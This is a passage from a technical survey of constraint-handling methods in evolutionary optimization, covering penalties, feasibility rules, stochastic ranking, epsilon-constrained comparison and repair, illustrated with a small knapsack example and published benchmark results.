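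This requires the function to have the same shape at every scale. Specifically, doubling the distances of the solution and the multipliers from their optimal values must quadruple the augmented Lagrangian's difference from its optimal value. Convex quadratic functions with linear constraints satisfy this. The results therefore hold only if the chain is stable and the function scales this way, and they don't cover curved constraints or landscapes with many local optima.

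This approach also has a drawback, which Atamna, Auger and Hansen discuss in *On invariance and linear convergence of evolution strategies*. An ordinary evolution strategy uses only the ranking of its candidates, so it behaves identically on $f$ and $f^3$. Once a constraint term is added to the objective, $f$ and $f^3$ can produce different rankings. Multiplying $f$ by a constant is less of a problem, because scaling the multipliers and weights by the same constant restores the ranking.

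*A Covariance Matrix Self-Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Optimization under Linear Constraints* (2018) compared a new strategy, which moves only within the space defined by the linear constraints, with several methods, including Atamna's code. The new strategy was among the best on a standard set of constrained problems. However, it needs the constraints in explicit linear form, which a simulator would not supply, while an augmented Lagrangian needs only the constraint values.

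*Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization* (2025) used CMA-ES with an augmented Lagrangian as a baseline on a problem with 5,000 variables. The objective fell by 1.2% in about the first 5,000 evaluations of a 500,000-evaluation run, then stopped improving. The paper attributes the early progress to the multipliers, which let the search move along the boundary. To keep the computation manageable, the experimenters had to stop CMA-ES from learning how the variables interact, so the stagnation may have had little to do with the constraint handling.

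Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis (2026), in *Hybrid Augmented Lagrangian Method for General Constrained Optimization via Evolutionary Algorithms*, use the classical augmented Lagrangian method as the outer loop and an evolutionary algorithm for each minimization. After each minimization, the method multiplies a constraint's weight by a factor $\beta$ if the violation exceeds a tolerance and divides it by $\beta$ otherwise. This is close to Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule with equal constants, but lowering the weight does less harm here because the multiplier still enforces the constraint.

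The classical guarantee of reaching a feasible point holds only if every minimization is accurate, which an evolutionary algorithm can't ensure. In experiments by Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis, the hybrid beat purely evolutionary methods and scaled better to problems with many variables. It also beat established numerical optimizers on landscapes with many local minima. Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts its multipliers in much the same way, as a later section explains.

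### What the user still has to set

Designers of adaptive penalties often present them as a way to avoid tuning. Most of them replace one weight with several other settings:

| Method | Settings |
|---|---|
| Bean and Hadj-Alouane | starting weight, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $k$ |
| Smith, Tate and Coit | exponent, starting threshold, rate at which it shrinks |
| Rasheed | starting weight, limits on each change |
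| Eiben and colleagues | weights on the nodes and how they change |
| Coello Coello | size of both populations, number of generations for each |
| Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis | starting multipliers and weights, $\beta$, limits on the weights, three tolerances, two stopping limits |
| Barbosa and Lemonge; Tessema and Yen | none, according to their designers |

The hybrid's list does not include the settings of its evolutionary algorithm. Schlüter and Gerdts (2010), in *The oracle penalty method*, count the same four parameters for Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule and complain that choosing them itself takes a lot of optimization effort.

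Defenders of this method usually argue that results depend less on these settings than they would on a fixed weight. This is plausible for the starting weight. With $\beta_1 = 3$, $\beta_2 = 2$ and $k = 1$, a knapsack search that starts at 0.01 passes the threshold after ten doublings, and one that starts at 1,000 drops below it after five divisions. If the values are in cents, so that the threshold is 1,000, a search that starts at 4 needs only eight doublings. A fixed weight set to any of these starting values would stay wrong for the whole run. But a real population may converge before the weight crosses the threshold, and then the correction comes too late.

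There is less evidence for the other settings. Coit, Smith and Tate reported robust results on two applications, and Coello Coello found his method more sensitive to the settings of the solution population, which any evolutionary algorithm needs, than to those of the weight population. All of them were testing their own methods. Even a method with no settings contains a formula that somebody chose, and Gen and Cheng's exponent shows that a small change in such a formula can change the winner.

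Schlüter and Gerdts reduced the settings to one, a guess at the best feasible objective value, which they call the oracle. An infeasible candidate whose objective is at least as good as the guess gets a penalty equal to its violation. Feasible candidates that beat the guess get a negative penalty, and those that fall short get a penalty roughly proportional to the shortfall. In the knapsack, a guess of 90 puts AC first with a penalty of 0, followed by the overweight sets AB and ACD with 1, while BCD gets 8.1. With a guess of 100, AC's penalty is 8.1 and the two overweight sets rank first. With a guess of 0, every feasible set ranks above every overweight one, as under a very high fixed penalty weight.

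Schlüter and Gerdts compared the method with the death penalty, a static penalty and Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule on 60 benchmark problems and reported good results. But the best setting is the value of the solution being sought, which is not known in advance, and the minimum penalty rule was hard to apply for the same reason. Schlüter and Gerdts therefore start with a guess and update it between runs. They advise against changing it during a run, because penalties calculated earlier would no longer be comparable with new ones.

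## Comparing candidates by feasibility rules

Most of the methods described so far combine objective and violation in one score, so something has to fix how much of one offsets how much of the other. Deb found a way to do without this exchange rate. His genetic algorithm compares candidates in tournaments of two, and three feasibility rules decide the winner:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
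2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

Deb credits the rules to a personal communication in 1992 from David Goldberg, who wrote a well-known textbook on genetic algorithms.

### Why the rules need no penalty weight

The rules don't require converting violation into units of the objective, because no tournament uses both numbers. If only one candidate is feasible, it wins regardless of either number. A tournament between two feasible candidates compares only their objective values, and one between two infeasible candidates (rule 3) compares only their violations.

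A program can therefore skip calculating the objective of an infeasible candidate, as it can under the death penalty. Deb thinks designers already work this way. For example, a designer who finds that a beam would break doesn't go on to calculate its cost.

The same rules can be written as a fitness function. For minimization it is

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is feasible,}\\ f_{\max} + \sum_j v_j(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

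where $v_j$ is the violation of constraint $j$ and $f_{\max}$ is the objective value of the worst feasible candidate in the current population, or zero if there is none. An infeasible candidate always has some violation, so it always scores worse than the worst feasible one. Multiplying the sum by 1,000 would change the scores but not the winner of any tournament.

The knapsack problem is a maximization, so an overweight set scores the lowest feasible value in the population minus its excess weight. Suppose that the population consists of BCD, ABC and ABCD:

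| Set | Value | Excess weight | Score | Score if BCD is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCD | 80 | 0 | 80 | – |
| ABC | 130 | 4 | 76 | −4 |
| ABCD | 140 | 6 | 74 | −6 |

This ranking reverses the ranking by value. Even without BCD, the lighter of the two overweight sets wins, so selection pushes towards the feasible region from the start.

The rules also block a route from BCD to the optimum, AC. Adding A gives ABCD, dropping B gives ACD, and dropping D gives AC. The second and third steps are improvements under the rules, because ACD is lighter than ABCD and AC is feasible. But the first step replaces a feasible set with an infeasible one, so ABCD loses to BCD. ABCD has the largest violation of all 16 sets, so it loses to every other set too.

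### Why Deb wanted a population and tournaments

The value of $f_{\max}$ depends on the population, but tournament selection ignores the size of the gap between two scores. If selection were proportional to fitness, ABC in the table would have 95% of BCD's chance of becoming a parent. If the set containing only D, worth 10, then joined the population, ABC's score would drop to 6 and its chance to 7.5% of BCD's, although neither set had changed.

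The three rules need only two candidates to compare, so even the crude single-change search from earlier sections can use them to decide whether to accept a change. They also suit differential evolution, a population method in which each new candidate competes with one existing candidate for its place. Deb concludes that classical methods, which move a single point through the search space, cannot use this approach. That is true of methods that follow the slope of a fixed function, but not of the single-change search.

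Deb left open how well the rules would work in evolution strategies, which usually rank all the offspring and keep the best instead of holding tournaments. The rules can be used this way in principle, because they put any set of candidates in a consistent order, apart from ties.

### Powell and Skolnick's earlier method

Powell and Skolnick (1993), in *Using Genetic Algorithms in Engineering Design Optimization with Non-Linear Constraints*, had already ranked every feasible candidate ahead of every infeasible one. However, they kept the objective in the score of infeasible candidates. In the form that Michalewicz gives, an infeasible candidate scores

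$$f(x) + r\sum_j v_j(x) + \theta,$$

$$\theta = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{\text{feasible}} f \;-\; \min_{\text{infeasible}} \big(f + r\textstyle\sum_j v_j\big)\Big).$$

The shift $\theta$ is the same for all infeasible candidates in the population and is just large enough that the best of them scores no better than the worst feasible candidate. The original version instead mapped feasible scores to numbers below 1 and infeasible scores to numbers above 1, a difference Michalewicz considers unimportant under ranking or tournament selection.

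In the knapsack population above, with $r = 1$, ABCD has a penalized value of 134 and ABC has 126. The shift of 54 lowers these values to 80 and 72, so ABCD ties with BCD and still beats ABC, even though ABC is lighter. When $r$ is above 5, ABC beats ABCD, as it does under Deb's rules.

The weight therefore still matters whenever two infeasible candidates are compared. If it is too low, selection can favor candidates with larger violations, and the search may settle at a false optimum outside the feasible region (described in a later section). On a test problem with five variables and 38 constraints, Deb found that Powell and Skolnick's method performed about as well as his own when the weight was large, but badly when it was small.

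### Results on nine problems

Deb tested the rules on nine problems with 2 to 13 variables, running each problem 50 times from different starting populations. Most runs represented candidates as real numbers instead of bit strings and used a crossover operator that usually places children near their parents, so two feasible parents have a good chance of producing a feasible child.

The first problem has two variables and a narrow, crescent-shaped feasible region that covers about 0.7% of the search space. Without the constraints, the objective would fall to 0 at a point outside the crescent. The best feasible value is 13.59, at a point on the boundary. Each run lasted 50 generations. Deb and Agrawal, in *A Niched-Penalty Approach for Constraint Handling in Genetic Algorithms*, give the detailed results:

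| Method | Runs within 1% of the optimum | Runs with no feasible solution | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility rules, real numbers | 29 of 50 | 0 | 13.62 |
| Powell and Skolnick with r = 1, real numbers | 17 of 50 | 11 | 16.35 |
| Feasibility rules, bit strings | 2 of 50 | 0 | 37.90 |

The rules reliably brought the search into the crescent, and by about generation 25 more than 90% of the population was feasible. Finding the best point inside the crescent was harder. Even with real numbers, 11 of the 50 runs ended more than 50% above the optimum. The comparison with Powell and Skolnick's method is fair in that both used the same operators and selection, but a weight of 1 was a poor choice for this problem.

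The rules also did well on g10, the eight-variable problem on which two searches with rising weights had ended outside the feasible region. With extra measures to keep the population diverse, all 50 runs found feasible solutions. Their median objective value was 7,220, about 2.4% above the optimum of 7,049, and 17 runs came within 1% of the optimum. The very low objective values outside the feasible region could not pull the search there, because the rules do not use the objective value of an infeasible candidate. Deb also used different crossover and mutation operators from the earlier tests, so the rules may account for only part of the improvement.

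On the welded beam problem, 28 of 50 runs that used the feasibility rules, real numbers and a diversity mechanism came within 1% of the best known cost. Without the diversity mechanism, the best design was within 2.6%. With mutation and more evaluations, all 50 runs came within 0.1%.

### Keeping feasible candidates different

Under the feasibility rules, as under a large penalty weight, copies of the first feasible candidate can take over the population, and crossover between identical parents produces nothing new. In Deb's version of tournament selection, the best candidate always gets exactly two copies among the parents. Without crossover and mutation, a single feasible candidate could therefore fill a population of 80 in seven generations.

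Deb therefore added niching, a way of limiting competition to candidates that resemble each other. It changes only the tournaments between feasible candidates:

1. Take a feasible candidate and draw another one as its opponent.
2. Measure the distance between them, with each variable scaled by its allowed range.
3. If the distance is below 0.1, compare their objective values as usual.
4. Otherwise, draw another opponent. If none of the feasible candidates drawn is close enough, the first candidate wins. The search for an opponent stops after a number of them equal to a quarter of the population.

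A mediocre feasible candidate can thus survive in a part of the feasible region where it has no close neighbors, which matters when the optimum is there. Deb gives the example of another crescent. Its optimum is in the lower half, but the first candidates found there may be worse than those in the upper half. Without niching, tournaments could eliminate the candidates in the lower half before crossover could improve them.

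Niching and mutation together have a large effect on g04, a problem with five variables and six constraints. Deb and Agrawal report that 18 of 50 runs without niching or mutation came within 1% of the best known solution, compared with 28 with niching alone and 47 with both. Deb's mutation at first changes one variable on average, by about 1% of its range, and later changes more variables by smaller amounts.

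Niching does not always help. It made no difference on the problem with ten variables and eight constraints, but mutation greatly improved the results. With mutation, the median run reached 24.409, about 0.4% above the optimum, compared with a median about 20% above it for the penalty with levels.

In *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022) name loss of diversity as the main problem with Deb's method. They note that it sometimes needs both niching and unusually high mutation rates to keep the search from converging too early.

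### Weights between the constraints

Deb claims only that the rules need no penalty parameter, and the niching distance and the mutation schedule must still be chosen. He used the same settings on all nine problems, which is some evidence that they don't need much tuning.

A less obvious choice lies in the words "total violation". With several constraints, rule 3 compares sums, and a sum needs a common scale. In the welded beam problem, the shear stress may not exceed 13,600 pounds per square inch, and the end of the beam may not bend by more than 0.25 inches. Suppose that one design exceeds the stress limit by 10% and another exceeds the deflection limit by 20%:

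| | Stress 10% over | Deflection 20% over | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw violation | 1,360 | 0.05 | the design that bends too much |
| Violation divided by the limit | 0.1 | 0.2 | the design with too much stress |

Deb divides constraint violations by their limits to avoid "any bias from any particular constraint". This is sensible, but it still weights the constraints, making one inch of excess deflection count as much as 54,400 pounds per square inch of excess stress. An engineer who considers excess stress far more dangerous than excess deflection might want a different ratio. The requirement that the beam be at least as thick as the weld has no fixed limit to divide by, so it needs some other scale.

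When there is more than one constraint, squaring the violations before adding them can also change which infeasible design wins. Deb, comparing his method with Powell and Skolnick's, remarks that squaring would make no difference to his, which is true if there is only one constraint. Suppose that one design exceeds two limits by 5% each and another exceeds a single limit by 8%. The plain sums are 0.10 and 0.08, so the second design wins. The sums of squares are 0.0050 and 0.0064, so the first one wins.

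These hidden weights are less dangerous than a penalty weight because they affect only comparisons between infeasible candidates, so no infeasible candidate can rank above a feasible one. These comparisons become rare once most of the population is feasible. But the weights influence where the search first enters the feasible region, and if the population converges early, the entry point may determine where the search ends.

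Rule 3 can also fail with a single constraint. Violation does not always decrease steadily on the way to the feasible region, so a search that minimizes violation alone can get stuck before it finds a feasible candidate. Deb acknowledged this possibility and left it for later study. He thought it might not matter much once a feasible candidate had appeared.

### Are the rules too strict?

The rules have the same effect as a very high penalty weight. In the knapsack example, any $r$ above 100 ranks all 16 sets as the rules do, because every overweight set then scores less than an empty knapsack. This value of 100 is ten times the threshold at which AC becomes the best set. Zhou and He proved a similar equivalence for suitable penalty coefficients. Critics can therefore object that the rules overpenalize, because a candidate just outside the boundary with an excellent objective value loses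 to any feasible candidate, however poor.

Under these rules, the crude single-change search finds AC in only 20.8% of runs when it starts with an empty knapsack, little more than half the share at $r = 11$, because from that start the rules give the same results as rejecting every overweight set. The share is also 20.8% when the search starts with a full knapsack. However, the search never gets stuck at the overweight set AB, because dropping either item leaves a feasible set, which the rules rank as better.

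Strict feasibility rules can protect a search from a misleading objective. In the earlier example, with a feasible peak at 2 and an infeasible one at 9, a candidate near 2 beats every candidate around 9 from the first generation.

In Deb's experiments, the rules succeeded on the welded beam problem once he had changed the coding and added niching. Much of the damage blamed on overpenalization may therefore come from a loss of diversity, which a designer can prevent without relaxing the rules. An optimum on the boundary of the feasible region was not a serious obstacle either. All six constraints are active at the optimum of g10, and six of the eight are active at the optimum of the ten-variable problem.

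When a wide infeasible gap separates the population from the best feasible region, niching can preserve candidates already on the far side, but feasibility rules do not reward candidates for moving into the gap. Methods that sometimes let a good infeasible candidate beat a feasible one therefore seem to have an advantage on such problems.

### Constrained dominance in NSGA-II

The rules became more widely known through NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives that Deb and three colleagues published in 2002. Such problems usually have no single best solution, so NSGA-II searches for a range of good compromises using Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

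Constrained dominance adds the constraints to this definition. Candidate $a$ constrained-dominates candidate $b$ if any of these conditions holds:

- $a$ is feasible and $b$ is not.
- Both are infeasible and $a$ has the smaller total violation.
- Both are feasible and $a$ dominates $b$ on the objectives.

NSGA-II changes only the rule for comparing two feasible candidates. Suppose the knapsack should have a high value and few items. AC is worth 90 with two items, and A is worth 60 with one, so neither dominates the other and NSGA-II can keep both. AC dominates BCD, which is worth less and has three items. AB, worth 100 with two items, would dominate AC on the objectives alone, but AC wins because AB is overweight.

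NSGA-II sorts the population into layers by dominance, and the new definition of dominance leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. A penalty is harder to use here because, as Rahimi and colleagues explain, the usual approach adds it to every objective. If one objective is a cost in dollars and another a weight in kilograms, the same penalty may be huge for one and negligible for the other.

The rules probably became a default partly because they are easy to program. A programmer changes only the function that compares two candidates, and users of a software library then get constraint handling without having to choose a weight. *Class ConstraintDomination*, from the Java optimization library Opt4J, implements the definition in the NSGA-II paper. Nebro (2022), in *Constraint handling*, describes two mechanisms in jMetal, another Java library. One uses the overall violation, following NSGA-II,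 and the other counts the violated constraints. Counting needs no common scale, but it does not distinguish small violations from large ones, a weakness that Richardson and colleagues had found in penalties based on such counts.

Researchers also build new methods on the feasibility rules. *Constraint Handling Techniques for Metaheuristics*, a review of the field, proposes eight variants based on these rules and on the epsilon-constrained method. The epsilon-constrained method relaxes the rules by treating sufficiently small violations as zero.

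## Stochastic ranking and the epsilon-constrained method

Under the feasibility rules, the overweight set ABCD can never beat BCD, although a short route from BCD to the optimum, AC, passes through ABCD. Stochastic ranking lets an infeasible candidate win some comparisons by chance. The epsilon-constrained method lets an infeasible candidate win on its objective value if its violation is small enough. Neither method needs a penalty weight.

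### Ranking partly by chance

Runarsson and Yao arrived at stochastic ranking through their work on critical penalty coefficients. When selection depends only on rank, all that a penalty weight does is settle how many pairs of neighbors the objective decides and how many the violation decides. They therefore set this balance directly, with a probability $P_f$. For a population of $\lambda$ candidates, the procedure is as follows:

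1. Put the candidates in random order.
2. Go through the order from top to bottom, comparing each candidate with the one below it.
3. If both are feasible, compare their objective values. If at least one is infeasible, compare their objective values with probability $P_f$ and their violations otherwise.
4. Swap the two if the loser stands above the winner.
5. Repeat the sweep $\lambda$ times, or stop earlier if a whole sweep makes no swap.

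This is a bubble sort except for the random choice in step 3. The evolution strategy then takes the top-ranked candidates as parents.

ABCD has the highest value of any set but also the largest excess weight, so it wins a single comparison against BCD, or any other set, with probability $P_f$. With $P_f = 0$ the procedure ranks candidates by the feasibility rules, and with $P_f = 1$ it ignores the constraints.

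At $P_f = 0.45$ a single comparison is close to a coin toss, but a candidate's final place depends on many comparisons. Runarsson and Yao use the binomial distribution to show how the bias builds up. If ABCD took part in 200 independent comparisons, its chance of winning more than half of them would be about 0.2% at $P_f = 0.4$, 7% at 0.45, 22% at 0.475 and nearly even at 0.5. This is why $P_f$ should stay below one half and why a small change in it can matter a lot. Extra sweeps also strengthen the bias, so Runarsson and Yao fixed the number of sweeps at $\lambda$ and varied only $P_f$.

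### How much chance works best

The tests used the same evolution strategy, functions and number of runs as the earlier comparison with scheduled penalties. Values of $P_f$ a little below 0.5 gave the best results. Whitacre (2007), in *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms*, gives 0.45 as the original recommendation.

Strict ranking ($P_f = 0$) gave worse results than $P_f = 0.45$ on six functions (g03, g04, g05, g11, g12 and g13). Four of these are the only functions in the set with equality constraints, and a fifth, g12, has a feasible region consisting of 729 separate spheres. Searching through infeasible solutions should help most on these two kinds of problem. On the other seven functions, strict ranking did about as well as stochastic ranking, which supports the view that strictness alone often does little harm.

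Raising $P_f$ from 0.45 to 0.475 improved the best solutions on most functions, most noticeably on g04 and g13. But at 0.475 only 6 of the 30 runs on g10 found a feasible solution, likely because g10's objective is misleading and infeasible candidates win almost every comparison based on it. On g06, lowering $P_f$ from 0.45 to 0.425 increased the number of runs that found the optimum from 20 to all 30.

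The best setting therefore depends on the problem, and for some problems it is close to a value at which the search fails. Runarsson and Yao also improved the results on g10 significantly without changing the ranking, by reducing a constant from 1 to 1/4. This constant controls how fast the evolution strategy adapts its mutation lengths. So a poor result with stochastic ranking is not always due to the choice of $P_f$.

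### Treating small violations as zero

The epsilon-constrained method grew out of a similar method that used a level of satisfaction, alpha. In *Constrained Optimization by Applying the Constrained Method to the Nonlinear Simplex Method*, Takahama and Sakai (2005) give each candidate a satisfaction level of 1 if it is feasible and a lower one if it is not. Candidates with a level of at least alpha compete on their objective values. To calculate the levels, the user has to choose a scale for the violations.

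The epsilon version uses the violation itself. For minimization, Takahama and Sakai (2008), in *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control*, define the comparison in a form equivalent to this:

$$x \text{ beats } y \iff \begin{cases} f(x) < f(y) & \text{if } v(x) \le \varepsilon \text{ and } v(y) \le \varepsilon, \text{ or if } v(x) = v(y),\\ v(x) < v(y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

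Here $v$ is the total violation, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance on $v$ that can change during the run. Many papers use the same letter for the tolerance on a single equality constraint, which is a different quantity. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the comparison follows the feasibility rules, and at $\varepsilon = \infty$ only the objective counts.

In the knapsack, each value of epsilon makes a different set the best:

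| Epsilon | Best set | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AC | 90 |
| 1 | AB and ACD | 100 |
| 3 | ABD | 110 |
| 4 | ABC | 130 |
| 6 | ABCD | 140 |

No linear penalty ranks ABD first. ABC scores higher than ABD when the penalty weight is below 20, and AC scores higher when it is above 6.7, so at least one of them is always ahead. On a graph of value against excess weight, ABD lies below the straight line from AC to ABC, and a point below such a line can't score highest under a linear penalty.

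Being able to select ABD does not help in this example. ABD is overweight, and a search that flips one bit at a time needs three flips to reach AC from ABD but only one from ABC. In another problem, however, useful intermediate candidates may lie in a dent of this kind, where an epsilon comparison could favor candidates that a linear penalty would never rank first.

Takahama and Sakai state that the best candidate under the epsilon comparison is also the best solution of a relaxed problem that allows a total violation of up to $\varepsilon$. They also state that, if the functions are continuous, any point the successive best solutions converge to as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero is an optimum of the original problem. A penalty method typically gets the same guarantee by raising the penalty weight to infinity. Both results assume that the search finds the exact optimum at each value of $\varepsilon$,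 which an evolutionary algorithm cannot guarantee.

### Shrinking epsilon to zero

A constant positive epsilon would leave the search free to return an infeasible answer. The method therefore shrinks epsilon to zero over the first part of the run:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon(0)\left(1 - \dfrac{t}{T_c}\right)^{c_p} & \text{if } 0 < t < T_c,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } t \ge T_c.\end{cases}$$

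The user chooses the generation $T_c$ at which epsilon reaches zero and the exponent $c_p$, which sets how fast it falls. The algorithm sets epsilon's starting value to the violation of the candidate one fifth of the way down the first generation, counting from the best.

If at least a fifth of the first generation is feasible, epsilon is therefore zero throughout and the method reduces to the feasibility rules. This would usually happen in the knapsack problem, where 11 of the 16 sets are feasible. It would also happen in the earlier example with a feasible peak at 2 and an infeasible one at 9, so the schedule would not lead the population to the infeasible peak. Takahama and Sakai consider keeping epsilon at zero good enough for many problems and recommend the schedule for those with equality constraints.

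Relaxing the comparison does not always help. Suppose epsilon starts at 6 in the knapsack example, with $T_c = 100$ and $c_p = 2$. ABC is the best set from generation 1, ABD from 19, AB and ACD from 30, and AC from 60. The crude single-change search then ends at AC in only 17.6% of runs, compared with 20.8% under the feasibility rules and 75% with the penalty weight that rises by half a unit per generation.

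The search does badly because, once epsilon drops below the violation of its current set, any change that reduces the violation counts as an improvement, however much value it loses. The search is therefore as likely to drop A as D. With a rising penalty weight, the first removals to count as improvements are those that lose the least value for the weight they save. The epsilon method would have less of this problem with a population, because it could compare several lighter sets and keep the more valuable ones.

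The exponent $c_p$ strongly affects how fast epsilon falls. A tenth of the way to $T_c$, epsilon is still at 81% of its starting value if $c_p = 2$, but at only 0.003% if $c_p = 100$. In a chapter of *Constraint-Handling in Evolutionary Optimization*, edited by Mezura-Montes (2009), Takahama and Sakai recommend setting $c_p$ between 2 and 100 and $T_c$ between 10% and 80% of the run.

Their 2008 version lets the schedule run ahead when the population is ready. After each generation, the algorithm looks at the violation of the $\eta$-th worst candidate. If this is already below epsilon, the algorithm skips one or more generations of the schedule. The table shows the average number of evaluations that successful runs needed to find a feasible solution within 0.0001 of the optimum, from 25 runs on each of four problems:

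| Problem | Fixed schedule | $\eta = 5$ | $\eta = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| g03 | 90,034 | 45,552 | 73,797 (6 runs failed) |
| g05 | 97,572 | 73,722 | 67,783 |
| g11 | 45,047 | 19,534 | 18,572 |
| g13 | 85,037 | 42,308 | 36,965 |

Skipping ahead with $\eta = 5$ halved the effort on g03 and g13, and every run succeeded. Raising $\eta$ to 6 made the search even faster on three problems but unreliable on g03, probably because epsilon shrank too quickly for the population to follow.

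### Results on equality constraints

The same four problems are the ones with equality constraints in Runarsson and Yao's set, so the results can be compared with those of stochastic ranking. Takahama and Sakai combined the epsilon comparison with differential evolution and used 200,000 evaluations per run, while stochastic ranking used 350,000. On g13, where lower is better, all their runs reached 0.05394, while the median for stochastic ranking was 0.05701. On g05, all their runs reached 5,126.5, while the worst stochastic ranking run ended at 5,142.5. The two methods were practically equal on g03 and g11.

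These results show that combining the epsilon-constrained method with differential evolution works very well on equality constraints, but not how much of the advantage over stochastic ranking comes from the epsilon-constrained method itself. Stochastic ranking was tested with an evolution strategy, which searches differently, and its published figures used $P_f = 0.45$, although 0.475 gave clearly better results on g13.

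Some of the reported values are slightly better than the true optimum. On g11, for example, every run reached 0.7499, although the exact optimum is 0.75. The constraint is $x_2 = x_1^2$, and a tolerance of 0.0001 on it lowers the best possible value by exactly 0.0001, so the runs found the best value that the tolerance allows.

In the 2009 chapter, Takahama and Sakai applied an improved version to 24 benchmark problems, with 25 runs on each. It found feasible and optimal solutions in every run on every problem except g20, for which it never found a feasible solution. This version has a mutation that estimates how each constraint responds to small changes in the variables, then moves an infeasible candidate towards the feasible region. The algorithm tries this mutation on about a tenth of the new candidates whose parent violates the constraints by more than epsilon. Because the mutation is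 close to repair, the epsilon comparison accounts for only part of the algorithm's success.

### What the settings mean

Both methods do away with the penalty weight, but each has a setting of its own:

| | $P_f$ | Epsilon | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | how often the objective decides when a candidate is infeasible | how much violation counts as zero | how much objective value a unit of violation costs |
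| Unit | none | that of the violation | objective per unit of violation |
| If the knapsack's values are in cents | stays the same | stays the same | 100 times larger |
| If the knapsack's weights are in units 1,000 times smaller | stays the same | 1,000 times larger | 1,000 times smaller |
| Value that gives the feasibility rules | 0 | 0 | above 100 in the knapsack |

$P_f$ is the easiest of the three parameters to carry over to a new problem because it has no unit. Epsilon has the unit of the constraint violation, but its schedule takes the starting value from the population, so the user sets only unitless numbers. Unlike a penalty method, neither method is affected by replacing the objective $f$ with $f^3$. With several constraints, both still need a common scale for the violations, as the feasibility rules do.

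The value of a dimensionless parameter can still be wrong for a particular problem, as $P_f = 0.475$ was for g10. But users of stochastic ranking have only a narrow range of values to try.

The settings also differ in what information they leave out. In stochastic ranking, ABCD beats BCD exactly as often as ACD does, although ACD is only one unit overweight and one flip away from the optimum. An epsilon of 1 lets ACD beat BCD and keeps ABCD behind. But epsilon is a sharp cutoff, so a candidate just beyond it loses to every candidate within it, however good its objective value. A penalty weight combines objective value and constraint violation in every comparison. With a weight of 15, ACD scores 85, BCD 80 and ABCD 50.

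### Later variants

Both methods work with many search algorithms because they change only how the algorithm compares candidates. In the 2009 book, Brest adds the epsilon comparison to a version of differential evolution that adapts its own parameters, and Leguizamón and Coello Coello use stochastic ranking in an evolutionary algorithm, an ant colony algorithm and a particle swarm. Stochastic ranking usually decides which candidates survive, but *On the use of stochastic ranking for parent selection in differential evolution* uses it to choose parents. *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* argues that using different penalty functions is equivalent to using different selection schemes, and proposes global competitive ranking as another scheme alongside stochastic ranking.

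*A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues, 2018) tested four methods in the same differential evolution algorithm, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier comparison. The objective or constraints of its 14 test problems change during the run, so speed mattered more than usual. The epsilon method and the feasibility rules had the lowest average error. Stochastic ranking needed the fewest evaluations when it succeeded, but it was less reliable. A fixed penalty reached the optimum most often.

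The ranking by error depended on how the experimenters measured error. If the best candidate was infeasible, they used the worst candidate in the population instead, because the usual measure ignores violations and had favored the methods that tolerate infeasible candidates.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*, try to avoid giving priority to either the objective or the violation. They object that the feasibility rules and the epsilon comparison always put violation first, and so may lead to a feasible solution that is not the best. Their method converts the differences between two candidates in objective value and in violation to whole numbers, according to the interval each difference falls in. The sign of the sum determines the winner, and a further rule settles ties.

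In tests on two standard benchmark sets, they report that search algorithms with this rule reached the feasible optimum faster and more reliably. But someone has to choose the intervals. With intervals 10 wide for the knapsack's value and 1 wide for its excess weight, ABC would tie with AC, as it does at a penalty weight of 10. The interval widths would then reintroduce an exchange rate between objective and violation.

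## Repair, decoders and representations that stay feasible

Stochastic ranking and the epsilon comparison must rank infeasible candidates against feasible ones. A search can avoid this by scoring only feasible solutions. Repair changes an infeasible candidate into a feasible one before scoring it. A decoder uses any candidate as instructions for building a feasible solution. A designer can also write mutation and crossover operators that produce only feasible children. With any of these methods, violating a constraint can't improve a candidate's score, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for violations.

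### Repairing an overweight knapsack

A simple repair for the knapsack repeatedly removes the item with the lowest value per unit of weight until the load fits. Items A and C are worth 10 per unit of weight, B is worth 8 and D is worth 5, so the repair removes D first and B second.

| Overweight set | Removed | Result | Best feasible set inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | D, B | AC (90) | AC (90) |
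| ABC | B | AC (90) | AC (90) |
| ACD | D | AC (90) | AC (90) |
| ABD | D, B | A (60) | AD (70) |
| AB | B | A (60) | A (60) |

Only ABD comes out worse than it should, because the repair removes D before B. A second pass that puts back whatever still fits would recover D.

Repair lets the search add A to BCD, a move that the feasibility rules block. The resulting set, ABCD, now scores 90 because repair turns it into AC. Starting with an empty knapsack, the crude single-change search from earlier sections therefore finds AC every time, compared with 20.8% of runs when it rejected overweight sets and 37.5% with a penalty weight of 11.

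This example makes the repair look better than it is, because applying it to a knapsack holding every item gives the best set without any search. If D were worth 25 instead of 10, the best set would be BCD, worth 95, but a search that had reached AC would be stuck there. Adding B would give a load that repair turns back into AC, and adding D would give one that repair turns into AD or CD, which are worth less than AC.

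### Whether to keep the repaired version

After scoring a repaired candidate, the program can leave the original string in the population or overwrite it with the repaired one. Overwriting is called Lamarckian, after the theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Using the repair only for scoring is called Baldwinian, after the idea that learning changes an animal's chances of survival but not its genes.

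In the knapsack example, overwriting each string with its repaired version turns ABCD, ABC and ACD into copies of AC, so a varied population can quickly become uniform. Without overwriting, the population keeps four different strings that all score 90, and crossover can still use their items. But selection treats all four the same, and the program has to repair the best string before returning it.

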